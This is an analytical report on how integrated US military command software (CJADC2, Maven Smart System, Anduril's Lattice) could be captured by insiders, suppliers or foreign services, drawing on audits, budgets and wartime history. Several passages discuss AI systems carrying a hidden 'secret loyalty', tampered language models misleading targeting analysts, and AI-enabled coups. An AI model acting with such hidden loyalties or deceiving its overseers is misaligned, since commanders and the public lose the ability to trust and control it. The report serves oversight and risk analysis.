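# Integrated battle networks as single points of capture: JADC2, the Maven Smart System and Lattice

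## What is a battle network, and what would it mean to capture one?

A battle network is the set of sensors, communications, processing, decision-makers and weapons with which an armed force finds and strikes targets. Armies have always had one in some form. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a 2021 study by Todd Harrison for the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the idea back to scouts, couriers, flags and field telephones. Armed forces are now joining the parts in shared software. The three best-known American efforts are Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2, now CJADC2), the Pentagon's concept for connecting sensors and weapons across the services and allies; the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence, targeting and command, built mainly by Palantir; and Lattice, Anduril's software for sharing data among sensors, vehicles and weapons and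 assigning them tasks. The services want speed, but forces that run on common software might also be easier for a small group to seize.

### One air strike, step by step

Command and control (C2) is the authority to direct forces, and the people and systems through which a commander exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides the subject into five questions: who commands, what forces, when, where and how. Law and rank determine the "who", while hardware and software provide much of the "how". Capture becomes possible when someone can operate the systems without holding the authority, or holds the authority but uses the systems for a purpose it does not cover.

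At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the invasion of Iraq, somebody thought they had spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course for the site at 2:48, and by 3 o'clock its bombs had left a large crater there (Benitez 2017, *It's About Time*).

All five parts of a battle network were at work in that hour. The sensor was whoever or whatever saw the man. Communicators carried the report to a headquarters and later the order to the aircraft. Processors, human or machine, turned the sighting into coordinates that a bomb could use. A decider approved the strike. The weapon was the bomber (the usual term is "effector", because a jammer or a cyberattack can fill the same role). The network needs all five, so an enemy can attack it through any of them, as the army officer McGiffin (2024) points out in *Mission (Command) Complete*. He contrasts this with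 the Abrams tank, which holds all five parts in one armoured hull: optics, crew, targeting computer, vehicle commander and gun. To take over such a tank, someone has to win over the crew or get inside.

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a case like Baghdad, finding means getting the report. Fixing means confirming that the man is Hussein and locating the building closely enough for a bomb, and tracking means making sure he has not left. In the target step, which can take longer than any other, the staff choose a weapon, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the likely harm to civilians, and get any approval required. Engaging means sending the order to the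 weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Assessing means studying the crater and working out whether the strike achieved its purpose. The Baghdad strike did not kill Hussein, and American soldiers captured him that December.

About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber turned. People spent that time checking, arguing and approving, and the new software is mainly meant to shorten this stage. The strike was carried out well but failed at its purpose. The crew had coordinates and an order, but couldn't tell from either whether the original sighting was right.

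### From separate equipment to shared data

Much of the delay in a kill chain comes from moving information between incompatible systems. In 2021 the Air Force's two newest fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, could not communicate directly, and CSIS describes U-2 spy planes carrying equipment to relay messages between them. Headquarters have the same problem. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit for Congress, describes "swivel chair" analysis, in which analysts collect data from several systems on several screens and type them by hand into yet another system. The Pentagon wants the data to arrive already combined, so that users can work from a common operating picture, a shared map of friendly forces, enemies and events.

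Such systems are usually called "software-defined". Functions that once sat in separate pieces of equipment become applications on shared data, and their owners change what the applications do by updating code. The second part of CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force* recounts an early attempt with radios. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon told its radio programmes to build only software-programmable sets, so that a waveform (the signal pattern that lets two radios communicate) could move from one model to another as a program. The main programme failed, but the idea has since spread to the whole network. The map, the target list and the tool that matches weapons to targets can all be applications that draw on one data layer, a shared store and format for information.

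*Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) calls for programmes to release updates to forces in the field more than once a week and to repair critical faults in less than a day. In one hypothetical case, a major weapons system cannot detect or react to enemy drones. Fixing this becomes the top priority for the next software release, and within weeks the same hardware performs far better.

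That is a military advantage, but it also means that whoever can issue the update can change the behaviour of every unit that installs it, for better or worse, without physical access to the equipment. McNamara and colleagues recommend commercial software as the default and advise the Pentagon against unrealistic demands for suppliers' source code. A force that followed this advice would sometimes depend on code it could not fully read.

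### Four degrees of capture

Capturing a battle network means gaining illegitimate control over it, either by breaking in or by abusing an official position, access rights or a role as supplier. Control comes in degrees. A captor may read the network's information, deny others its use, falsify what it shows, or issue orders that others obey. Decades before targeting software existed, the radio war between Britain and Germany included examples of nearly all of these.

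An early case of reading an enemy's network came during the retreat to Dunkirk in 1940, when British radio enthusiasts overheard the Luftwaffe sending its ground controllers the names of roads and towns, estimates of Allied troop numbers and the routes of the withdrawal. West recalls in *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)* that the discovery helped to start a search for German speakers like her. A listener changes nothing on the network, and its users may never learn that someone is listening.

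Denial is easier for the victim to notice. From October 1943, Lancaster bombers of the RAF's 101 Squadron carried German-speaking operators who searched for the frequencies of the German night-fighter controllers and jammed them. According to The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946), the Germans responded with Morse code, then very short transmissions, then continuous music that broke off suddenly for an order. Russian forces also jammed the control links to Ukrainian drones in Crimea in 2014, a case that CSIS takes from Christian Brose's book on the kill chain.

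An attacker falsifies a network by leaving it working while changing what its users believe. On the night of the Normandy landings, fourteen British bombers flew slow, overlapping circuits off Boulogne and Le Havre, dropping metal foil at fixed intervals. The radar echoes moved towards the coast at about eight and a half knots, the pace of an invasion fleet, but the only vessels below were a few motor launches. The historian Alfred Price, in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, asked Robert Cockburn, the scientist behind the scheme, what would have happened if German aircraft had flown over and seen no ships. Cockburn answered that a frightened young radar operator would report a fleet, his neighbours would report it too, and soon there would be a broad arrow on the situation map at headquarters. After that, he thought, a pilot who reported empty sea would probably not be believed. This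 was only a planner's expectation, but it explains well why a common operating picture is worth falsifying. Modern crews depend on such pictures even more. The human eye picks out objects at about two miles or less, CSIS notes, and a fighter pilot shooting beyond that range can fire on the computer's identification alone.

Issuing orders is the hardest degree of capture. On the night of 22 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel, German pilots heard a second controller who spoke perfect German and contradicted the first. High-powered transmitters in England made the signal seem to come from the pilots' own ground stations. Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* explains that listeners at RAF Kingsdown first had to find the frequency the Germans were using that night and pass it to the transmitting station. The false controllers told pilots to land at once or to patrol somewhere else. The real controller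 furiously warned his pilots to beware of another voice. SMU's *Operation Corona* relates that when the Luftwaffe tried women as controllers, the British put German-speaking women on the air too.

Accounts of Corona mostly describe confusion, so it is a better example of denial than of command. Pilots who hear two conflicting voices stop trusting either. A false order counts as the fourth degree only if a person or machine treats it as genuine and acts on it. Pilots in 1943 judged an order by the speaker's voice and manner. On a software network, they are more likely to trust an order because it came through the proper application from a user account with the proper rights, so a captor who holds such an account doesn't need to imitate anyone.

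### Who might do it

The British were outsiders who had no rights in the German network and had to find a way in. Foreign intelligence services and criminal hackers are in the same position today. Most concern about domestic seizures of power focuses on people with much closer ties to such networks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how a few people might use advanced AI to take over a state, argues that the greatest risk comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

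A lawful commander who exceeds his authority already has a real office, valid credentials and subordinates who are used to obeying him. He does not need to defeat any security, because the software may be unable to distinguish his unlawful order from his lawful ones. An insider with technical access, such as an administrator or engineer who maintains accounts and databases, has no right to order a strike but may be able to change what the map shows or the records of who has that right.

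A supplier writes the code and issues the updates. Forethought's main concern about suppliers is an AI system with a "secret loyalty", which appears to serve the armed forces while working for someone else. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would not be easy to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, but expected this to become much easier as AI took over the work of building AI. The four kinds of captor can overlap or combine. For example, a president can pressure an administrator, or a foreign intelligence service can recruit a supplier's engineer.

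### Breaking a network and taking it over

Defence planners have thought hard about single points of failure, components whose loss stops the whole system. A system may also have single points of capture, places from which one person or group could control the whole, and these need not be the same as its points of failure. Much less of the published case for integration deals with points of capture.

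The Space Force usually operates 30 to 32 satellites for GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Because 24 are enough to cover the globe, an enemy who destroys a few achieves little. CSIS rightly offers this as a model of graceful degradation. But the Space Force commands all the satellites, so anyone who gained its power to send them instructions would control the spares too. The spares would then help keep the system working for the captor if some satellites were lost.

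The swivel-chair headquarters is the reverse case. It may sit in one building, and one missile might put it out of action. But to deceive its commander, an attacker would have to tamper with several unconnected systems, or hope that none of the analysts retyping the data noticed the discrepancies between screens. Retyping is slow and wasteful, and nobody designed it as a safeguard, but it means that many people see a false report before it can lead to an order. A field telephone line is a simpler example. Anybody with pliers can cut it, but that gives them no authority over the soldiers at the other end.

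The Pentagon's JADC2 concept would link the services' sensors into one network. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, this would remove the possibility that an enemy could cripple a force by destroying one key sensor. That is plausible, but it assumes the attacker wants to stop the network from working, whereas someone trying to capture it would want to keep it running for their own use.

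### Two rival claims

The worry is that integration removes human and organisational barriers. Today, anyone who wants to use an army against its own state must persuade many soldiers to go along, and Forethought considers soldiers' reluctance to follow unlawful orders an important historical check on power. Machines that did the soldiers' work would remove that check. Forethought's researchers conceded in 2025 that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking alone to make a coup possible, so their argument is about where automation is heading.

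McGiffin describes a less dramatic version that needs no robots. American commanders have long practised "mission command", giving subordinates a goal and letting them decide how to reach it, in large part because headquarters were too far from the fighting to decide for them. If software gives headquarters a live picture of the fighting and quick analysis, commanders have less practical reason to delegate. McGiffin is writing about efficiency and does not present this as a danger, but subordinates who no longer decide anything have fewer occasions to object.

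Those who doubt the danger reply that integration spreads information but leaves force in the hands of many people in many units. More officers see the same map, so more of them can notice an operation that makes no sense. The U.S. Air Force still tells commanders to delegate the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information, and for planned missions that authority normally rests with the crew. There is also no single network to seize. CSIS expects a "network of networks" that can split into smaller ones, and complained in 2021 that no one "owns" JADC2 as a whole, because each service controls its own programmes and budgets. That divided control, though frustrating for planners, should reassure anyone worried about capture.

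Neither claim holds everywhere. Some weapons already fire without waiting for a person, such as the close-in guns that defend warships against missiles, because there is too little time for anyone to decide. Software can also add human barriers as readily as it removes them. Forethought itself proposes that orders to military AI systems pass through several officials or need the approval of more than one. Much therefore depends on the details, especially how much data, code and administrative access the supposedly separate networks share, and how many weapons still have an operator who can refuse.

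## Is JADC2 one system or many?

JADC2 is a concept, a set of goals that the Pentagon laid out in 2019 to steer spending on many separate systems so that they could exchange data. In briefings from 2020 to 2024 that GAO reviewed, the officials in charge said that JADC2 was not a single box, platform or system, that it was not a programme with a fixed cost and schedule, and that it had no single defined end-state. They had also moved away from the original slogan of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

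Whether anyone could capture JADC2 therefore depends on who runs the systems grouped under the name. As long as separate offices run them, with their own money, accounts and suppliers, a captor has to capture them one at a time. Since early 2026 the Pentagon has been trying to bring some of the most important systems together.

### What each service built

The Pentagon first managed the idea through a committee, a "cross-functional team" that the deputy secretary of defense chartered in January 2020. Its members came from the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands, the eleven headquarters that direct American forces in operations. The team held meetings and issued guidance but did not buy systems. A strategy and an implementation plan followed in March 2022. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined", the military's word for operations with allies, to the name. Demarest (2023), in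 *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*, quotes Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (below, "the AI office"), as saying the new letter signaled that American forces always fight alongside partners.

In February 2024 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2. It grew out of the AI office's Global Information Dominance Experiments, according to *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024). About every three months, the experimenters try new ways to combine live data on operational networks. One result was a link between two large data systems at Central Command. Planners there used to ask the operations staff for a plan, ask the logistics staff separately whether they could supply it, and then merge the answers in slide decks.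 Now they can see supply problems as they draw up the plan. Central Command also told GAO that methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day.

The services' own projects differ in kind. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center dates the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) to 2018, a year before the Pentagon set out JADC2. ABMS is now part of a wider Air Force and Space Force network meant to let commanders direct forces from many scattered places. The Navy's Project Overmatch is developing a common architecture for a fleet that has to keep communicating while spread out and under attack. The Army's Project Convergence consists mainly of exercises and experiments, as CSIS's *Pathways to Implementing Comprehensive and Collaborative JADC2* points out, whereas the other two are engineering efforts.

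The services train and equip forces, but the forces are used by the combatant commands, which have data projects too. GAO listed examples at eight of the eleven commands. Of these, Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network comes closest to a complete kill chain. It gives users a continuously updated picture of targets, along with applications for planning and carrying out strikes across services and with allies. The Pentagon's research and engineering office led work on the prototype, and by April 2025 the network was becoming a "program of record", an official programme with its own lasting funds.

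### What GAO found in 2025

GAO interviewed officials at all eleven commands, and several could not explain how their projects fitted into CJADC2. Air Force officials and some at the commands said the team's strategies and plans had not changed how they thought about command and control. The Pentagon had no measurable goals and no framework for deciding which investments counted. GAO expected the services and commands to keep working "largely in isolation" and to achieve CJADC2 slowly, if at all.

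Rules about data also kept the systems apart. Officials give command and control data a high classification because it shows where forces are, and they may restrict each level of classification to certain networks. The military departments can set a classification but have no authority to arrange transfers of data between levels, and officials blamed this for some of the longest delays. One database critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia carries a marking that bars all foreigners. Intelligence agencies often don't share their data with the wider Pentagon.

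GAO treats all this as an obstacle, and it is one for legitimate analysts, but it also means that someone who gets into one network cannot automatically read the next. In 2023 the AI office set out to build a system to connect the data sources. After a change of leadership, it chose software that links data where they are already stored, and its officials told GAO that the department would have no single repository or integration layer.

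GAO made three recommendations: set up a framework with clear guidance and measures of progress, share the lessons of experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the second and third but only partly accepted the first, arguing that a review process it was still introducing would serve that purpose. GAO's web page for the audit lists all three as open, meaning GAO has not yet confirmed any action on them.

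### Two billion dollars for one screen

The Pentagon is now putting money into a different remedy, giving everyone the same product. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* reports on a budget line called Mission Command Applications, which pays for software licences and engineering for the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on it in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 it asked for more than $2 billion, and it plans to request over $1.9 billion a year from 2028 to 2031, for a total of more than $9.6 billion over five years. More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to Maven, which the Pentagon is also making a program of record.

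Budget officials wrote that they wanted to consolidate "software-centric C2 onto a single pane of glass" and to leave behind "fragmented deployments". A single pane of glass is one screen through which users reach many sources. Those sources can stay in separate databases, so the plan doesn't contradict what the AI office told GAO. But it would remove the mismatched screens that made a swivel-chair headquarters hard to deceive. If everyone uses the same software, whoever controls it might falsify what they all see without touching most of the databases behind it.

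These figures are requests. As of August 2026, Congress had passed neither the defence authorization nor the defence appropriations act for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The services are also still requesting their own funding. Munoz, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, puts the Army's request for its main command and communications programmes, including the new battlefield network NGC2, at $3.7 billion, well above the joint request.

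### The office that might run it

People have been proposing a central manager for years. Shephard Media's *Congressional criticism prompts creation of new office to oversee JADC2* covered an earlier office for acquisition and integration, set up while the services still funded and managed their efforts in parallel. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who directed the Joint Staff's command and communications work, wanted some centralization but resisted a single office that would take over the services' programmes. Experts interviewed by CSIS were split on the idea, and one liked it because it would give Congress someone to blame when systems failed to work together.

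The latest version of the idea appeared in early 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite*, citing unnamed sources, described an office that would merge Maven with Edge Data Mesh, software for passing data between networks, into one "Enterprise C2 Suite". In February the Air & Space Forces Association's *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* (2026), a letter from an advocacy group to senators, asked for a study of who should be in charge. It compared CJADC2 with the Golden Dome missile defence programme, where one general has a $175 billion budget and a deadline, and reports directly to the deputy secretary. CJADC2 belonged to the AI office, which had many other duties and since August 2025 had reported to the undersecretary for research and engineering, one level below the deputy secretary.

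In a memo on 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan". He asked planners to assess whether the department needed a single manager reporting directly to its leadership, and whether Maven should move permanently into "a potential CJADC2 Program Office". He did not create that office. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reported that he also told the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to hand Maven's system administration to the AI office, and its role in authorizing Maven and the associated cloud systems to the research and engineering undersecretary. This matters for capture because the AI office reports to that undersecretary, so the people who run the software and the people who judge whether it is safe to run are now in one chain of command.

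By August the Pentagon had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as Maven's programme director, and sources said she was also steering work related to the proposed office. An official asked about the department's plans said only that it was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The AI office may move again. Senate staff told DefenseScoop (2026) in June that their committee's bill would place it under a new undersecretary for cyber, information and networks.

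Consolidation has gone ahead without the office. In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that personnel had used to analyze data. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) adds that all the combatant commands now use it and that the department is working to bring in supply, budget and readiness data.

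### The case for planning to be cut off

Mark Seip objected to this direction in December 2020, long before it had a billion-dollar budget. In CSIS's *Bad Idea*, he argued that JADC2's planners were designing for centralization, with central clouds, long-distance links and a complete picture of the battlefield at headquarters. Chinese officers had studied how heavily American forces relied on fragile long-distance links and intended to attack them early in a war. The experiments the services offered as proof were scripted, and nobody jammed or hacked the participants.

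Seip wanted planners to assume that small groups of units from different services would often fight cut off from headquarters. He thought the system should be ready to break down into these groups and reconnect to higher levels of command when it could. Units would carry their own sensors, process data on the spot, use signals that are hard to detect and train together regularly. He cared more about a common data format than a common network, because he wanted any two units that met to be able to share what they knew.

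Seip was worried about breakdown, but his design would also help against capture. Units that can fight without a headquarters can also ignore one that somebody has taken over, and they can check the shared map against their own sensors. But they would first have to realise that something was wrong, which would be difficult if the map was falsified well enough to look normal.

The Pentagon usually describes CJADC2 as many capabilities that exchange data, which implies that there is no centre to lose. In October 2024 Pentagon officials listed twelve functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. The eighth is to decentralize execution by sending subordinates "mission-type orders", the kind used in mission command. This concedes part of the case made by critics like Seip, but many separate capabilities can still rely on one set of accounts or one source of data. The seventh function is to manage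 authorities such as rules of engagement, so anyone able to alter those records might change what subordinates believe they may do. Joint spending is also weighted towards the centre. The joint budget includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections, against more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven, though the services pay for their own battlefield equipment.

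### How much of the barrier is left

Bureaucratic division has probably made American forces much harder to capture as a whole. Until recently, a captor who wanted to falsify the information reaching every command would have needed access to many systems with different administrators, data formats and classification rules. Nobody planned this as a defence. GAO and the Air & Space Forces Association both treat the separation as a fault to correct, and neither asks whether any of it is worth keeping.

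Dividing JADC2 into many systems never protected the individual systems, though. Someone who controlled the Joint Fires Network would have had the targeting picture for the Pacific, whatever the Navy and the Army were doing elsewhere. A seizure of power at home might need only Northern Command, whose area includes the United States, or a single large formation. One such formation, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, produced 62 software updates in ten months on one deployment, and its targeting team handled 55 targets a day. Its officers think AI could raise that to 5,000. Division also doesn't stop the people who oversee all the offices, as Feinberg's memo showed.

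Division can also help an intruder, because nobody sees the whole system. The House Armed Services Committee complained in 2026 about fragmentation between the Pentagon's cybersecurity and IT organisations, and its bill would order a review of who is accountable. A single programme office would at least give Congress one place to ask questions.

The remaining barrier is mostly below the combatant commands, where the services still run their own networks under their own managers. *Overmatch's New PM Brings a Fast-Follower Approach to C2* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that Colonel Craig Clarkson took over Project Overmatch in June 2026, and *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates* (Host, 2026) still describes the project as the Navy's own contribution to CJADC2. The Pentagon's nuclear command system is also a separate effort. A false order that starts in a joint headquarters generally has to cross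 into a service's network before it reaches a weapon.

Edge Data Mesh, which Anduril builds under a $100 million agreement, is one such crossing. An official quoted by MeriTalk called it a "data delivery bridge" between the commands and the services' tactical systems. The Enterprise C2 plan would put that bridge and Maven under the same management. Separate budgets don't guarantee separate software either. The Army's NGC2 uses products from Anduril and Palantir, which also supply Edge Data Mesh and Maven, respectively. If those products share code or update systems, a captor inside one of the companies could reach both the joint headquarters and the Army without crossing between their networks.

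## How much of the work of targeting runs through Maven?

The Maven Smart System is closer to the decision to strike than any other product that American headquarters share. It puts reports from many sensors on one map, and on the same screen a user can pick a target, choose a weapon and order the attack. How much a captor would gain depends on which steps of the kill chain run through Maven and how many people still have a say in each.

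### From watching video to choosing targets

Project Maven, which the Marine colonel Drew Cukor ran from 2017, began as a way to cope with too much video by having software screen it before analysts did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in 2022 the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first models useless and disconnected them. Later the models spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of their detections were still wrong.

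Google, an early contractor, withdrew from Maven after its employees protested in 2018. That year Cukor began working with Palantir and others on a display for Maven's output, which grew into the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Artillery officers were now using a system that had begun as a tool for intelligence analysts.

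### A strike, click by click

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, often in formats that only one kind of equipment uses. A translation layer, which Palantir calls an "ontology", converts the data into common objects. A radar track and a video detection might both be attached to one vehicle, with a type, a place and a time. Applications can then use the vehicle's record without having to process the original formats.

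The people at this stage are mostly engineers, who connect the feeds and write the translation rules. The AI chief told Congress that these engineers met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). It isn't public who may change the rules or whether a second person has to check the changes. One bad rule could mislabel vehicles on every screen that uses it.

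Computer vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person confirms or rejects each box. This review may be a real check or a formality. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that operators had switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy slipping, but one officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Outsiders can't tell which is more common, because the Pentagon does not publish current error rates or the share of boxes that people reject. The project's budget is classified, and for years the Pentagon has exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests.

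A confirmed detection enters a workflow, a digital queue that passes it from person to person. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which Stanley moved a detection into the workflow with three mouse clicks. The item goes from analysts to the officers who choose targets, and the chain of command approves the request to strike. At this point the staff should also make the usual legal and civilian-harm checks. It is unclear from public descriptions whether they do so inside Maven, and whether the software would block an order if they skipped a check.

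Next, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one. How the algorithm weighs these factors isn't public either. Someone able to alter the fuel records could influence the choice without forging an order.

The user can then order the strike with a click. It is unclear whether the click sends instructions directly to a weapon's own control system or only sends a message to a crew. Well-informed people describe this step differently. In April 2026 a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing a picture and a platform for command and control were "fundamentally different things", and said Maven might become the second kind. But the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) had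 already called it a command and control platform seven months earlier. In Probasco's account the order goes to a firing unit, so people still receive it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens by quoting Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not say how many humans, or whether they have any source of information besides Maven.

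Finally, the user watches the result through surveillance feeds, and analysts can store their damage assessments in Maven too. Anyone who relied on Maven both to choose a target and to judge the strike would have no independent check on either. Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, writes that the war's targets included an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, where at least 120 children died. The American government has not formally admitted responsibility, so the public doesn't know whether the school was processed as a target in Maven or who checked it.

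### What language models add

Maven uses vision models to find objects and language models, which it reaches through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, to let users ask about those objects in ordinary words. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action. Until 2026, Maven relied on one company's model, Anthropic's Claude, for this work. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over the terms of use.

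Company documents that CSIS reviewed list several tools built on these models. One answers questions about files that users upload, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools, and a third lets people who can't program build and release new functions. Maven also has a feature that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies and then sends it automatically. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's "Agent Network" project aims to embed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, in command systems such as Maven.

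A person still chooses what to ask the language model and decides whether to follow its answer. That answer is harder to check than a yellow box on a video, where an analyst can see whether the box contains a truck. An analyst doesn't have time to recheck all 5,000 detections behind a summary before the target moves, so someone who had tampered with the model could mislead users without altering any picture they were likely to open. Nobody has published how often commanders in the Iran war followed a language model's suggestion.

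### Thirteen thousand targets

The war began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and 13,000 in 38 days, according to Stanley, an average of about 340 a day. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave much higher figures, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising an extract from Manson's book. They said computer vision had raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and language models had then raised it to 5,000. The much lower strike rate in the war suggests that 5,000 is the number of targets the system could process in a day, rather than the number forces struck.

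*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley has used the 13,000 figure both for the strikes that Maven helped with and for the campaign as a whole. Either nearly every target went through Maven at some stage, or officials are crediting it with the campaign's total. Some of the claims about speed are also imprecise. Within two pages of testimony, Stanley credits Maven with cutting targeting "from days into seconds" and with cutting the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours.

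The evidence that Maven has displaced other systems is better, though imprecise. Stanley said in March that work now done in one system used to take "about eight or nine". He hasn't named them, and a headquarters that switched them off would no longer have them to compare with Maven. European Command has publicly gone furthest toward replacing older systems. Stanley told Congress that the command and his office had turned Maven into a unified command and control system to replace the command's older common operating picture. Transportation Command, by contrast, calls Maven one of several tools it uses.

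The number of users has grown quickly, though the exact figures are uncertain. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* put the number of licences in the hundreds in May 2024, when the Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September. In May 2026 Stanley reported "over 50 thousand" users and a fourfold increase during the war, which conflicts with Mazol's January figure unless the two officials were counting different things, such as accounts and active users.

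### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted evidence that Maven replaces people comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series the 18th Airborne Corps began in late 2020. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports at least ten exercises. Participants search for possible targets, identify and locate them, discard any they may not lawfully hit, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. They begin with simple simulations and end by firing live ammunition at practice targets. Developers updated the software every 90 days, in time with the exercises, and company engineers sat with the troops to teach them and collect complaints.

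Probasco reported that the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a cell handles targets that may soon move. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

This comparison is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Many interviewees had helped build the system. The report has no table of targets, times or errors for either cell. The 2003 staff were fighting a real war, and the corps had the benefit of two more decades of progress in sensors and communications. The headcounts may not cover the same jobs either, since the 20 presumably exclude the engineers who kept the software and its data feeds running. CSIS quotes the comparison and *Beyond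 Targeting* restates it, but neither adds a second measurement.

Other estimates point to a smaller saving. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has said that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. Hvylya, drawing on The Economist, traces this to a classified study. benvanroo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a commentator's blog post, describes one senior targeting officer handling 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without. Planning a campaign and working through a queue are different tasks, so these figures don't contradict each other. A tenfold saving seems more plausible than a hundredfold one.

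It matters a lot for capture whether Maven cuts the number of people involved in targeting tenfold or a hundredfold. Suppose a captor inserts a false target, and each person who handles it independently has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and raising the alarm. With 2,000 people, someone will almost certainly raise the alarm. With 200 the chance is about 87 per cent, and with 20 it is about 18 per cent.

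This comparison simplifies how real staffs work. Most of the 2,000 probably saw only a fragment of the work and had little chance of spotting anything wrong, whereas a member of the cell of 20 may see the sensor picture, the target and the weapon together. But all 20 look at the same map, so a forgery that fools one will probably fool the others.

A commander who wants an unlawful strike also has to win over or replace only 20 people in the cell, instead of 2,000. He still needs the crews who fire the weapons, and Scarlet Dragon did not reduce their number.

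### Making Maven permanent

In his March memo, Feinberg gave the department until the end of September 2026 to make Maven a program of record with its own lasting funding. The memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including one to move all Maven contracts to an existing Army purchasing agreement. Feinberg also let the research and engineering office extend the deadline for any task that threatened to disrupt service to commanders.

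The deadline has passed, apparently without a public announcement that the work is complete. As late as 22 September, Harper was still describing the transition as something Feinberg had ordered. Any delay matters because the instructions included handing over the system's administration, and until that is done, outsiders can't be sure which office's staff manage the accounts. Another former senior official, or perhaps the same one, told DefenseScoop in April that such a rushed job probably had security flaws, but this was a suspicion without examples.

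Permanent status should bring formal training, tougher testing and named people to hold responsible, all of which make abuse harder to hide. But it also makes Maven harder for the Pentagon to replace. The official who distinguished the two kinds of platform thought that if Palantir made Maven the main command platform, the Pentagon would be locked in for a decade.

The department is bringing supply, budget and readiness data into Maven, which takes it well beyond targeting. At a conference covered by Defense One, Stanley said the war had exposed the lack of a good way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. Someone who could read all these data would learn which forces can fight and for how long, as well as what they are aiming at.

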